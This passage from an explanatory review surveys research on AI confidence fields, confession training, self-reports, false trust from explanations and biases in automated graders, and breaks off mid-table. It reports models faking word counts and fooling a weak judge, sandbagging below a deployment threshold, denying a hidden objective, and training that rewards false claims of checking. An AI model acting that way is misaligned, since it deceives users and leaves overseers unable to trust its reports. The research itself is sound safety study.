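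Token probabilities are no more stable. Kim and Kang found that the same answers had an average probability of 15% after a bare question and 73% after the prompt that had produced them. The AUROC of token probabilities rose from 0.57 to 0.76, while that of stated confidence stayed at 0.70, so either method can have the higher AUROC, depending on the prompt. This matters less for the comparison in Kumaran's study, which used multiple-choice questions for the models without hidden thinking, because the prompt had only a small effect on AUROC with that format.

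Changing the layout can also reduce accuracy while barely changing the model's stated confidence. Aggarwal trained a 3-billion-parameter model to decline unpredictable questions, then gave it yes-or-no questions that it could answer by reading a panel of figures. When the prompt left room for reasoning, the model stated about 90% confidence and was right 95.8% of the time. When a rigid format asked for only a decision and a probability, its stated confidence averaged 84.0%, but it was right only 57.2% of the time. Accuracy fell by almost 39 points and stated confidence by about 6.

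The rigid-format figures pool 409 answers from seven trained versions of the model, and the prompts also differed in other ways, such as whether they offered a search tool. The training probably explains why the stated confidence changed so little, because its examples contained only two probabilities, 90% for yes and 10% for no. The model did sometimes state other values, such as 60% or 70%, but none of its training examples expressed doubt. Other models may not behave this way, but this case shows why a confidence field that works in one layout needs to be tested again in another.

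Some templates ask the model to state its confidence in words, and readers also judge confidence from the tone of the reasoning. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) had a language model score how decisive each step of a chain of thought sounded, from 0 to 1. The reasoning of QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, scored 0.75 on competition maths, where the model got 87% of the answers right. On a very hard set of expert questions, it got only 11% right, but its reasoning still scored 0.55. These figures can't give a calibration error, because decisiveness is not a probability and a model can be sure of a step without being sure of the answer. But they suggest that tone is a poor guide to how hard the model found the question.

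Gani and colleagues also compared the tone with three estimates of the model's internal confidence, based on its activations, its token probabilities, and how consistently it repeated a step. They conclude that training a model to reason doesn't by itself bring its wording closer to its internal confidence, and that prompts written for this purpose mostly fail on reasoning models. But the three estimates often disagreed. For QwQ-32B on the expert questions, they were 0.82, 0.61 and 0.70, so how much the tone's 0.55 understates the model's confidence depends on the method.

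### Training a model to give better numbers

Evidence suggests that models could give better numbers than they do. Kale trained probes on the activations of the five open-weight models after they had answered, and the probes' AUROC was 0.07 to 0.15 higher than that of the stated numbers. AUROC depends only on the order of the answers, so a probe couldn't raise it just by lowering every number by the same amount, though that could improve calibration. The higher AUROC therefore means that the activations held information missing from the models' ratings.

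One way to bring that information out is to reward a model for accurate confidence during training. Damani and colleagues (2025) proposed a method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. As Finlay and colleagues describe it, the model earns a reward for a right answer and loses some of it according to the Brier score of its stated confidence. With equal weights, the reward for one answer is

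$$R = c - (p - c)^2$$

where $p$ is the stated confidence and $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability $\pi$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \pi - \pi(1-p)^2 - (1-\pi)p^2$$

The expected reward is highest when $p = \pi$, so overstating or understating confidence lowers it. Its value there is $\pi^2$, so it also rises as the model is right more often. Without the separate reward for right answers, the model would get the same reward for a deliberately wrong answer marked 0% as for a certain right one marked 100%.

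Finlay and colleagues trained the same starting model in several ways, including with RLCR. Their own method, CALIBER, has the model state its confidence before and after its reasoning. Training compares the earlier number with the share of the model's attempts at that problem that succeeded, and the later number with whether that particular attempt was right. The table shows results for a model with 7 billion parameters, using the later number for CALIBER. The model trained on maths problems, so the trivia questions in the last column were a different kind of question from those in its training.

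| Training | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | Accuracy, maths | ECE, obscure trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format only | 0.208 | 0.644 | 76.1% | 0.720 |
| Reward for right answers | 0.211 | 0.502 | 78.9% | 0.789 |
| RLCR | 0.092 | 0.753 | 78.6% | 0.546 |
| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.806 | 78.0% | 0.296 |

Rewarding only right answers made the model slightly more accurate but eliminated whatever discrimination its confidence had. This is a plausible side effect of a reward that doesn't depend on the stated confidence. RLCR and CALIBER improved both calibration and discrimination with almost no loss of accuracy. The maths scores are probably slightly too high for every method, because the researchers used the same test questions to choose which version of each model to report.

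The training only partly carried over. All four versions got about 5% of the obscure trivia questions right, and even the CALIBER model's stated confidence was off by about 30 points. Training for calibration can also lower accuracy on other tasks. A larger model trained with RLCR got 43% of graduate-level science questions right, compared with 60% for the version rewarded only for right answers. That result comes from a rerun of RLCR and may not hold for the original.

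Finlay and colleagues also trained models with the targets swapped, to see whether it matters which number has which target. On maths, the smaller model's calibration error was slightly lower with the swap, at 0.024. But on all three sets of unfamiliar questions, both model sizes were better calibrated with the original targets. The larger model's error on graduate-level science was 0.025 with the original targets and 0.143 with the swapped ones. The trained models also revised their numbers in the right direction, but only slightly. On unfamiliar questions, the smaller model's confidence rose by about 5 points after a right answer and fell by about 4 after a wrong one.

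### What "confidence: 90%" can tell a user

If a model has no known track record, a user who sees a single "confidence: 90%" can't conclude that such answers are right 90% of the time. The number is probably a better sign that the model would keep its answer if allowed to withdraw it. It also doesn't cover the other fields, such as the "why" entry.

The number becomes informative when the user has a record of how often earlier answers were right. Suppose a company has checked 50 answers that its template marked 90%, and 40 were right. For similar questions, it should read "90%" as roughly 80%. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. The company needs a new sample if it changes the model, adds a field to the template, rewords the prompt or moves to another kind of question, such as from maths to trivia.

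The company should also check some answers with lower numbers. If answers marked 60% are wrong much more often than those marked 90%, the company can use the field to help decide which answers a person should review first, even if neither number is accurate. If almost every answer is marked 90% or more, or if answers with lower numbers are wrong no more often than those with higher ones, sorting by confidence won't save any work.

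## Training a model to report honestly on its own answer

A template can end with a field in which the model reports whether it followed the instructions. In the 3,599 example, the user might require the model to test every prime up to the square root and then state whether it did. A model that stopped at 53 could still write "yes". OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to prevent this by rewarding honest reports during training.

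In a *confession*, the model lists every instruction that its answer should have satisfied, including unstated ones. For each one, it judges whether the answer complied and gives evidence. It then lists any uncertainties and difficult judgement calls. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model didn't manage this, but it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence as if it had. In its confession, it marked the instruction as failed and noted that the first sentence didn't seem to have 12 words.

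### How the training works

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in four steps:

1. The model answers a request as usual.
2. A system message, which comes from the developer and not the user, asks for a confession. The model writes it with the request and its answer in view.
3. A separate model, the judge, scores only the confession. It checks whether the list of instructions is complete, whether the verdicts are accurate, and whether the uncertainties are all there.
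4. OpenAI applies this score to the confession but not to the answer.

The confession's reward makes the tokens of a good confession more likely without reinforcing the tokens of the answer. A model that lost reward for admitting a violation would learn to hide it, but with separate rewards, a model that cheats can keep any reward its answer received and get more for admitting the cheating. OpenAI used confession training 25% of the time, on different examples from ordinary task training, according to the Center for AI Safety's ML Safety Newsletter.

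The judge has no answer key, whereas rewards for accurate confidence compare a number with a known result. A confession earns its reward by convincing the judge that it is accurate.

### What the 4.4% measures

OpenAI tested the trained model on tasks designed to make it misbehave, for example by cheating, ignoring instructions or making up facts. Averaged over these evaluations, the probability that the model broke an instruction and then didn't confess was 4.4%. It would be easy to misread this as the share of violations that went unconfessed, but it is a share of all answers:

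$$P(\text{unconfessed violation}) = P(\text{violation}) \times P(\text{no confession} \mid \text{violation})$$

A model would score 4.4% if it broke instructions in 88% of its answers and failed to confess in 5% of those cases, or if it broke them in 10% of its answers and failed to confess in 44% of those. A user therefore can't tell from the average how far to trust a confession that reports no problems.

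OpenAI attributes almost all the missed violations to genuine confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model failed to detect its own mistake. This is reassuring about the model's honesty, but users most need warnings about the mistakes a model misses. A model that wrongly treats testing primes up to 53 as enough for 3,599 will honestly report that it met every requirement.

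### Asking for a report and rewarding an honest one

Asking a model to report on its own answer brings some of the benefit even without training. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAI's model before and after a newer round of confession training. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference, because the untrained model already tended to report good behaviour or not to mention the bad behaviour. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to name the instruction it had broken and less likely to write that it was unsure whether it had misbehaved.

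The model would show this change if it had become more honest, but also if it had only learned to check its answers more thoroughly. The ML Safety Newsletter describes the trained model as much more likely than the default to confess. But its figure compares what the model volunteered in its answers with what it admitted in its confessions, so the gap includes the effect of asking for a confession.

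OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept. Barak and colleagues want to test it at a larger scale and use it in all the environments in which OpenAI trains its models. Nobody outside the company seems to have repeated the training on a model of similar size.

In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, Rocchia (2026) tested what happens when a developer requests a report without training the model to write one. GPT-5.6 Sol read 100 logs in which an agent had sent a database query and never received the result. A user then asked a question that only the missing result could answer. Rocchia prompted the model to answer and then fill in a structured record with a section for anything unresolved.

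In 71 of the 100 records, the model declared that nothing remained open. It made the same declaration in 99 of 100 records for matching logs in which the result had arrived. If half of a company's logs had a missing result, a record declaring that nothing was open would still leave a 42% chance that something was missing:

$$\frac{0.71}{0.71 + 0.99} \approx 0.42$$

The section for unresolved matters had some effect. The model stated the gap in 29 records, compared with 5 when it used a much shorter template without that section. But in a second run, which also covered the answers, the model never disclosed the gap in the record when it had left it out of the answer. It mentioned the gap in both the record and the answer in 30 cases, and in neither in 70.

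Adding "Be honest in your response" to the prompt, without any template, reduced the number of answers that omitted the gap from 73 to 9, while 70 omitted it with the template. Most of the more honest answers still relied on the outdated data and only added a caveat. Rocchia wrote the template and was the only human rater, and the experiment covers one model and one scenario. Unlike in OpenAI's experiment, the model wrote the record together with its answer and wasn't trained to write it, so comparing the two can't show whether the timing or the reward matters more.

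### Asking a model how it would behave

Other self-reports are predictions of what a model would do. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran twelve model versions from six companies through nine evaluations and asked each version to predict its own results. One evaluation measured, for each school or university subject, how often a model abandons a right answer when a user objects. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never do so in any subject.

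The researchers scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation. They gave a score of 0 to any model that predicted the same rate everywhere.

| Information in the prompt | The model's predictions about itself | The model's predictions about AI agents in general | Other models' predictions about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
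| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Models predicted their own behaviour no better when the question was about them than when it was about AI agents in general. The table favours the other models' predictions because they are averaged, which tends to cancel out errors. But even when compared one at a time, the models' predictions from the exact questions fitted their own behaviour (0.27) hardly better than other models' behaviour (0.25). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models mostly describe how they expect AI assistants to behave.

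The models also predicted better behaviour from themselves than from AI agents in general. In the six evaluations where a high rate meant harmful behaviour, the rates they predicted from a description were 0.15 lower for themselves, on a scale from 0 to 1. The most recent models predicted their own behaviour no better than earlier ones. Training models on records of their own behaviour improved only narrow predictions, and it also changed the behaviour they were supposed to predict.

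A model that confesses can reread the answer it is reporting on, so these results don't show that confessions fail. They matter more for template fields about the model's habits, such as "How do you check your sources?" An entry there is best read as a guess about how AI assistants behave, and probably a flattering one.

### When honesty earns the most reward

The argument for confessions is that telling the truth is the easiest way to earn the reward. Barak and colleagues give the example of a programming task so hard that a model has a 10% chance of solving it and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so cheating is the better strategy for the answer. Denying the cheating in the confession might also work half the time. But the model can easily show how it cheated, so honesty is the better strategy for the confession if the judge accepts that admission more than half the time.

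To put this more generally, let $v$ be the probability that the judge accepts an honest admission, and $d$ the probability that it catches a false denial. If the judge either accepts or rejects the whole report, honesty earns more when

$$v > 1 - d$$

A judge can therefore be bad at finding violations as long as it is good at recognising them once the model points them out. OpenAI tested this on the sentence-length task with a weak judge that couldn't count well. During training, the model learned to fool the judge by putting false word counts in its answers. The same judge also scored the confessions, yet the model eventually confessed to nearly all its violations.

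Sentence length is easy to check because anyone can recount the words. Suppose instead that a model has taken a subtle shortcut in a long data analysis. The judge would notice it unaided 5% of the time, and would understand and accept an honest explanation 90% of the time. A false denial would then succeed 95% of the time, so the model would get more reward for hiding the shortcut than for admitting it. These numbers are invented, but dishonesty could easily earn more reward than honesty when the work is hard to check.

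The judge also can't see what the model knows. A model could earn the reward by confessing only what an attentive reader would conclude from the answer. Its confessions would look honest whenever the judge could check them, but they would leave out anything that only the model could report.

### Admitting what happened without explaining why

Most of the evaluations improved with training, but one that tested for *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, seemed to get worse. The model read in its instructions that OpenAI wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent failures, it admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it did so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues consider these borderline cases, but the missing motive is the most important part for a reader who wants to know why the model gave those answers.

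They also tested whether confessions help another model detect what influenced an answer, such as a planted hint. In many tests, a monitor that read the confession did worse than one that read the chain of thought, although adding the confession helped in some cases. This is unsurprising because OpenAI designed confessions to report broken instructions, and following a hint may not break any. A confession can therefore be accurate about compliance without making the "why" field more faithful. Its fixed structure also limits what it can reveal, because a model may answer the listed questions honestly and leave out anything they don't cover.

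### Training a model to admit what it was told to hide

OpenAI designed its evaluations to cause misbehaviour in the answer, but that doesn't necessarily give the model a reason to lie about it afterwards. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) did give a model such a reason in *Spilling the Beans*. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which it answered a factual question, rightly or wrongly, and then truthfully said whether its answer was correct. They then gave it tasks with a secret objective and told it to keep the objective confidential. In one task, an agent booking conference travel had to choose only American Airlines flights, even though they cost far more.

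When the researchers asked the original model directly, it always denied having a secret objective. The trained model almost always admitted it, and falsely admitted to one at most 1% of the time when it had none. But admitting the objective also meant disobeying the instruction to keep it secret. In a separate test where the user's instructions conflicted with the developer's, the training reduced how often the model followed the developer's from 72% to 61%. The researchers doubt that disobedience is the main explanation for the admissions, but their tests can't fully separate it from honesty.

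The training worked much less well when the researchers wrote the errors and the model learned only to admit them, not to produce them. GPT-4.1 already judged 99% of such answers correctly before any training, so there was little dishonesty to correct. On questions where the model consistently believed a wrong answer, training it to report the truth mostly failed to carry over to the secret objectives, while training it to report its own belief worked considerably better. If this also holds for confessions, a judge that detects mistakes the model doesn't recognise could weaken the training by rewarding the model for admitting them.

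This kind of training may not need a separate report. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, got their best results by training models on general examples of honesty and using prompts that encouraged it. *Split Personality Training* (2026) separates the reporter more strictly, by putting it in an add-on that stays switched off while the model writes its answer. Training the reporter therefore can't change the answers, whereas confession training adjusts the weights that produce them.

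### False confessions

A model may also confess to something it didn't do, so even a detailed admission needs checking. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B admitted to four traits it hadn't been trained to have, such as inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a control model with no implanted fault gave a specific and alarming confession, but its details came largely from the question.

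An admission is usually easier to check than a denial, because it points to something specific. For denials, Rocchia recommends comparing the report with a record that the model didn't write. If a log contains a query without a result, a program can reject the model's claim that "nothing remains open" without judging whether the model was honest.

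## How structured answers persuade people and automated graders

Most readers have no log to compare an answer with, so they have to judge it by what they see. A template adds reasons to the answer and puts both under labels. Either change could make a wrong answer more convincing, as Qian and colleagues warned about their own template.

The effect of the reasons needs to be tested separately from the effect of the labels. Suppose three groups of readers see different answers to the question "Is 3,599 prime?" The first group sees only "Yes." The second sees a short paragraph: "Yes. No smaller prime divides it. I tested every prime up to 53, and I'm 95% sure." The third sees the same sentences under the labels "what", "why", "how" and "confidence". The difference in acceptance between the first two groups shows how much the explanation persuades readers, and the difference between the second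 and third shows how much the labels add.

Most experiments with readers compare answers with and without explanations. They provide useful evidence about "why" fields, but little about headings or numbered steps. They mainly study *false trust*, which occurs when a reader accepts a wrong answer because of its presentation or explanation.

### Judging answers that readers can't check

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who could follow an explanation but probably couldn't check the answer. They recruited high-school graduates online, 25 for each of five conditions. Each participant saw eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, along with DeepSeek-R1's answers, four right and four wrong. Participants decided whether to accept each answer, and earned 25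 cents for every correct judgment plus a fixed $3.

The conditions differed in what came with the answer. One group saw the answer alone. A second also saw the *reasoning trace*, the full text of R1's hidden thinking, and a third saw a short summary of the trace instead. The other two groups read explanations by a different model, DeepSeek-V3. One of these groups read a *post hoc explanation*, for which the researchers told V3 to explain why the answer was correct, even when it wasn't. The other read a *dual explanation*, for which they asked V3 for reasons the answer might be correct and reasons it might be incorrect.

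| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Post hoc explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Dual explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues found that post hoc explanations raised people's acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong ones by 3.8. Reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, and people who saw the traces told right answers from wrong ones as well as people who saw the dual explanation. These figures only partly support the paper's conclusions, which are that traces and post hoc explanations both made people accept more answers whether or not they were right, and that only the dual explanation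 helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

The dual explanation had the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, 7.3 points below the answer alone. But each percentage in the table comes from about 100 judgments, so chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

The researchers also calculated a false trust rate:

$$\text{false trust rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{all answers accepted}}$$

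They write that reasoning traces and post hoc explanations significantly increased this rate. But in their results, it was highest for people who saw no explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% for the post hoc explanation, 41.9% for the trace and 40.9% for the dual explanation. The rate can fall even when people accept more wrong answers, if their acceptance of right answers rises by more, as happened with the post hoc explanation. The share of wrong answers accepted is more useful for someone worried about people accepting wrong answers.

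### What a dual explanation contains

One problem was to evaluate an integral, and R1's answer was right. The supporting half of the dual explanation derived the answer with a symmetry argument and integration by parts. The opposing half listed mistakes someone could make, such as treating an even function as odd, or calculating one part as −1 instead of 1, which would lead to option B.

R1 had made none of these mistakes, so the opposing half gave readers steps worth checking rather than evidence against the answer. It also reminded them that the answer could be wrong, which might make them more suspicious of everything. General suspicion can't account for the whole effect, because people who saw the dual explanation accepted more right answers than people who saw only the answer. The dual explanation could also be twice as long as the one-sided explanation, with up to 250 words for each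 half, so some of its advantage may come from the extra material.

A template could include a field for reasons the answer may be wrong. In this experiment, however, V3 argued about R1's answer. A model that fills in such a field about its own answer may argue less forcefully or choose harmless objections.

### Feeling that one understands the model

After each problem, participants reported whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They answered yes for 83.0% of the post hoc explanations and 56.5% of the reasoning traces, even though the post hoc explanations were less connected to the model's reasoning. V3 wrote them after seeing only the question and the answer, so it had no information about how R1 had worked. The traces at least contained text that R1 had produced on the way to its answer, although such text isn't always faithful.

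That sense of understanding was also a poor indicator of whether the answer was right. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Some may have called a trace helpful because they had already decided to accept the answer, so these figures don't show that the sense of understanding misled them.

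Palod and colleagues also cite *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), in which people who saw responses one at a time rated those with unfaithful explanations as just as trustworthy as those with genuine ones. Template users normally see only one "why" entry, with nothing to compare it to.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran a larger experiment in which 308 people answered general-knowledge questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Participants had help from a fictional assistant called Theta, whose answer was right half the time. The researchers also varied whether the answer included an explanation and whether it included links to sources. They kept every explanation to one paragraph, so the results concern content, not layout.

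The researchers deliberately used post hoc explanations. For each question, they asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer was correct, and also why the wrong answer was correct. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
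| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without explanations, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding explanations raised agreement with both, though for wrong answers the rise was only 14 of the 308 participants. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the quality of the justification at 5.52 when the explained answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. When a wrong answer came with an explanation, the share who said they would probably ask a follow-up question fell from 65.3% to 27.6%, so an explanation can discourage questions that might expose a mistake.

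Sources worked better, raising agreement with right answers by 6.2 points and lowering agreement with wrong ones by 10. Much of that protection disappeared when people also saw an explanation, and agreement with wrong answers rose from 68.2% to 76.9%. Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened one gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. The links were real and mostly accurate. A template can't guarantee that if the model writes references from memory, as Zhao and colleagues' test of invented citations showed.

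Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One supported the answer that Brazil has two-thirds of its continent's population, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, a share of about half. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the contradictory explanations and 83.3% of the consistent ones. Because the contradictions arose by accident in only three questions, something else about those questions may explain part of the difference. Still, readers can notice the Brazil error without outside knowledge. A "why" field that requires figures gives them more chances to catch such errors than one that accepts general statements.

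A separate problem is that the confidence field may not help people spot wrong answers. Palod and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, in which people saw the confidence scores of an older kind of AI system. The scores brought people's trust closer to the system's accuracy but didn't make their decisions more accurate. Among answers with similar scores, people still couldn't tell which were wrong.

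### More persuasion without better decisions

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations persuade people more when they are worded more persuasively. The 320 participants read a description of a person and predicted either whether a student would pass a class or whether an adult earned more than a certain income. Some saw only GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70% of the time, while others also saw a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

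People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with no explanation. A mildly persuasive explanation had a similar but less certain effect, and an extremely persuasive one had a smaller effect, perhaps because its exaggerated language put people off. None of the explanations clearly changed how accurate people's decisions were. In an exploratory analysis, people's willingness to follow wrong predictions rose at least as much as their willingness to follow right ones.

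In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) found that people trusted wrong answers with deliberately misleading explanations almost as much as right answers with honest ones.

### Why some studies find that explanations help

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report a much more favourable result in *LLM4Trust*. Twenty volunteers answered 12 questions that asked them to judge the trust between two members of a trust network, which records who trusts whom. Their accuracy was 28.97% higher and their confidence 24.73% higher with explanations written by a language model than without them.

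Part of the disagreement between the studies may come from how often the AI is right. For a yes-or-no decision, let $p$ be the share of the AI's answers that are right. Let $\Delta_R$ be the change in how often people accept right answers when they see an explanation, and $\Delta_W$ the change for wrong answers. The change in people's accuracy is then

$$\Delta_{\text{accuracy}} = p\,\Delta_R - (1-p)\,\Delta_W$$

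A gain in overall accuracy, like the one in the trust network study, can come from persuasion alone. Suppose an explanation makes people 10 percentage points more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. If the AI is right half the time, as in the experiments by Palod and Kim and their colleagues, the gain on right answers and the loss on wrong ones cancel out. If it is right 90% of the time, people's accuracy rises by 8 points, although they are no better at spotting mistakes. Researchers need to report results for right and wrong answers separately to show whether readers have become better judges.

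The bigger difference is probably whether readers can check what they read. An explanation of a trust network might include the facts that Ana trusts Ben and Ben trusts Carla, and a reader who has the network can look up both. Readers in the study by Marusich and colleagues couldn't settle the answer this way, because a student's study habits and family background don't determine whether the student passes. The links and contradictions in the study by Kim and colleagues also gave people something to check, and those were the features that reduced agreement with wrong answers.

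Palod and colleagues asked participants whether they could solve each problem themselves, which allows a rough test of this idea. The table shows how often participants correctly judged the AI's answer.

| Participant's own view | Answer only | Post hoc | Summary | Trace | Dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer | 80.0% | 76.9% | 79.2% | 63.6% | 61.5% |
| Might solve it with more time | 47.4% | 61.0% | 51.8% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
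| Can't solve it | 46.7% | 51.2% | 57.0% | 58.9% | 56.7% |

People who already knew the answer did best without an explanation. The post hoc explanation helped by 13.6 points among people who might have solved the problem but by only 4.5 among those who couldn't, as one would expect if some people in the first group could follow the argument and test it. The dual explanation showed the same pattern less strongly, and the trace barely showed it. The summary, by contrast, helped people more when they couldn't solve the problem. The table is suggestive at best, because people sorted themselves into these groups and the groups differed in size.

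The content of a template's "why" field therefore matters more than its presence. An entry such as "59 × 61 = 3,599" helps because a reader can check it.

### What automated graders prefer

Developers often use a language model as a *grader*, which scores other models' answers or chooses the better of two. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* that most earlier research studied graders choosing between two answers, and that these graders tend to prefer the longer, more elaborate answer whether or not it is correct.

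Gao and colleagues tested six graders that scored one answer at a time from 1 to 10. They took 50 good answers and had GPT-4o write altered versions, for example with unnecessary detail, visible step-by-step reasoning or an appeal to authority. These additions mostly did not raise scores. GPT-4o gave the original answers an average of 9.12 and the wordier versions 8.78. Most graders also scored answers with visible reasoning slightly lower than the originals. GPT-4o's average fell to 3.94 for answers that cited a wrong or irrelevant authority, about the same as for answers with factual errors (4.00).

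This is encouraging, but the test was unlikely to detect a preference for rigorous-looking answers, because the researchers had chosen original answers that already scored close to 10, leaving little room for additions to raise the score. The low scores for bad citations are also difficult to interpret. The researchers say they kept an altered answer only if a GPT-4o grader gave it at least 9, which doesn't fit with GPT-4o's average of 3.94 in the main test. Marking down an answer for an irrelevant reference may also be correct grading.

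Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, told graders to be strict, which lowered the average score from about 8.5 to 5.5 and left more room for scores to rise. They added favourable and unfavourable cues to answers to 4,500 questions while keeping the factual content the same. Across seven graders, the favourable cues that raised scores did so by an average of 0.02 points (GPT-4.1) to 0.24 points (Llama 3.1 8B). Unfavourable cues lowered scores by 0.36 to 0.94 points. The table shows the effect of individual favourable cues on Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over nine sets of questions.

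| Favourable cue | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| A statement that the answer has undergone careful revision | +0.78 |
| A few neutral, scholarly terms | +0.17 |
| A few extra explanatory phrases | +0.16 |
| An academic-style citation | +0.02 |
| A label attributing the answer to GPT-4 | +0.01 |
| A note that 92% of reviewers found the answer helpful | −0.46 |

Most of the cues that suggest rigour had little effect, and the citation had almost none. The exception was the claim of careful revision, which closely resembles the last field of many templates, where the model reports that it has verified its work. That claim added more than three-quarters of a point to the grader's score, although the answer itself was identical. The increase was 1.15 points on graduate-level science questions, where a false claim of checking would be hardest to detect.

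Neither study compared the same answer with and without labelled fields, so neither shows whether graders reward a template's layout independently of its contents.

### Where the bias sits inside a grader

Xu and colleagues also studied the activations of three open-weight graders, using probes and steering much as Cox and colleagues did. For each kind of cue, they found a direction that separated a grader's activations for answers with the cue from those for answers without it. When they steered along the direction for an unfavourable cue, the grader scored a clean answer as if it had that cue. When they steered the opposite way, it scored an answer with the cue almost as if the cue weren't there. A random direction of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect. The direction for a different cue had about half the effect, so the biases seem to partly overlap.

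The researchers could also predict from the activations when a cue would lower a score. On three sets of questions held out from training, their predictor reached an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.63 for a language model that read only the text. A developer could use such a predictor to flag suspicious scores from an open-weight grader.

These results show that the directions can control a score, but Xu and colleagues do not claim that graders normally arrive at biased scores this way. They ran the steering experiments on three unfavourable cues, so the bonus for "careful revision" may have a different mechanism.

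### Whether the grader should also fill in a template

If a template can improve a model's answers, it might also improve a grader's verdicts. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models grade 600 answers to very hard exam questions. The prompts ranged from the task alone to the task plus detailed rules, examples and a step-by-step procedure for reaching the verdict.

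The graders were right 96.5% of the time on average. The prompt rarely changed their accuracy, but it did change which mistakes they made. Detailed prompts lowered *leniency*, the share of a grader's errors in which it accepts a wrong answer rather than rejecting a right one, by 28.9 percentage points. This drop affects few answers, because a grader with 96.5% accuracy makes only 21 errors on 600 answers. If the number of errors stays the same, about six of them change from wrongly accepting an answer to wrongly rejecting one.

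The graders also had the correct answer, so they mostly had to compare two answers. A grader without an answer key depends much more on the reasoning it reads and is more likely to be misled by a convincing mistake. The longest prompt combined a procedure with rules and examples, so the experiment can't show what the procedure alone contributed.

In the other two grader studies, detailed instructions changed the scores but not the bias. Gao and colleagues found that a detailed rubric lowered scores overall, but altered answers still scored below the originals by about as much as they did with a one-line prompt. Xu and colleagues found the same imbalance between favourable and unfavourable cues whether or not the grader was told to be strict or to reason first. Structure seems to help more when it changes what the grader has to examine, as in Saldivar and Slivinski's step-by-step review of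 proofs.

### How a grader's preferences could shape a model

A grader's preferences become more important when its scores serve as a training reward. In a common form of training, a model writes several answers to the same question, and the training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose the reward for an answer is

$$R = q + b\,x$$

where $q$ is the quality of the answer as the grader sees it, $x$ is 1 if the answer includes a claim of careful checking and 0 if it doesn't, and $b$ is the bonus for that claim. The difference from the average reward for the question is then

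$$R - \bar R = (q - \bar q) + b\,(x - \bar x)$$

If a question is too hard for the model, all its answers may be equally bad, so $q - \bar q$ is zero. Only the second term remains, and training will favour answers that claim careful checking. Even a small bonus can have this effect, because the model can easily add the claim to any answer but may be unable to solve the problem. This account is simplified, and training on questions where answer quality varies will also favour better answers.

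Human raters could have a similar influence. Companies train models partly on which answers people prefer, and Kim and colleagues suggest that models probably explain their answers by default because people prefer longer responses. Their participants rated the justifications for wrong answers as highly as those for right ones. A reward based on such ratings would encourage models to give explanations whether or not they are true. Palod and colleagues suspect that this kind of training made the post hoc explanations in their study so convincing, but they didn't test it.

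Xu and colleagues state that graders' biases spread into the models trained with them, but they tested only the graders. Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on either the original answers or high-scoring altered ones. The table shows the scores that two graders gave the resulting models.

| Training answers | GPT-4o as grader | JudgeLM as grader |
|---|---|---|
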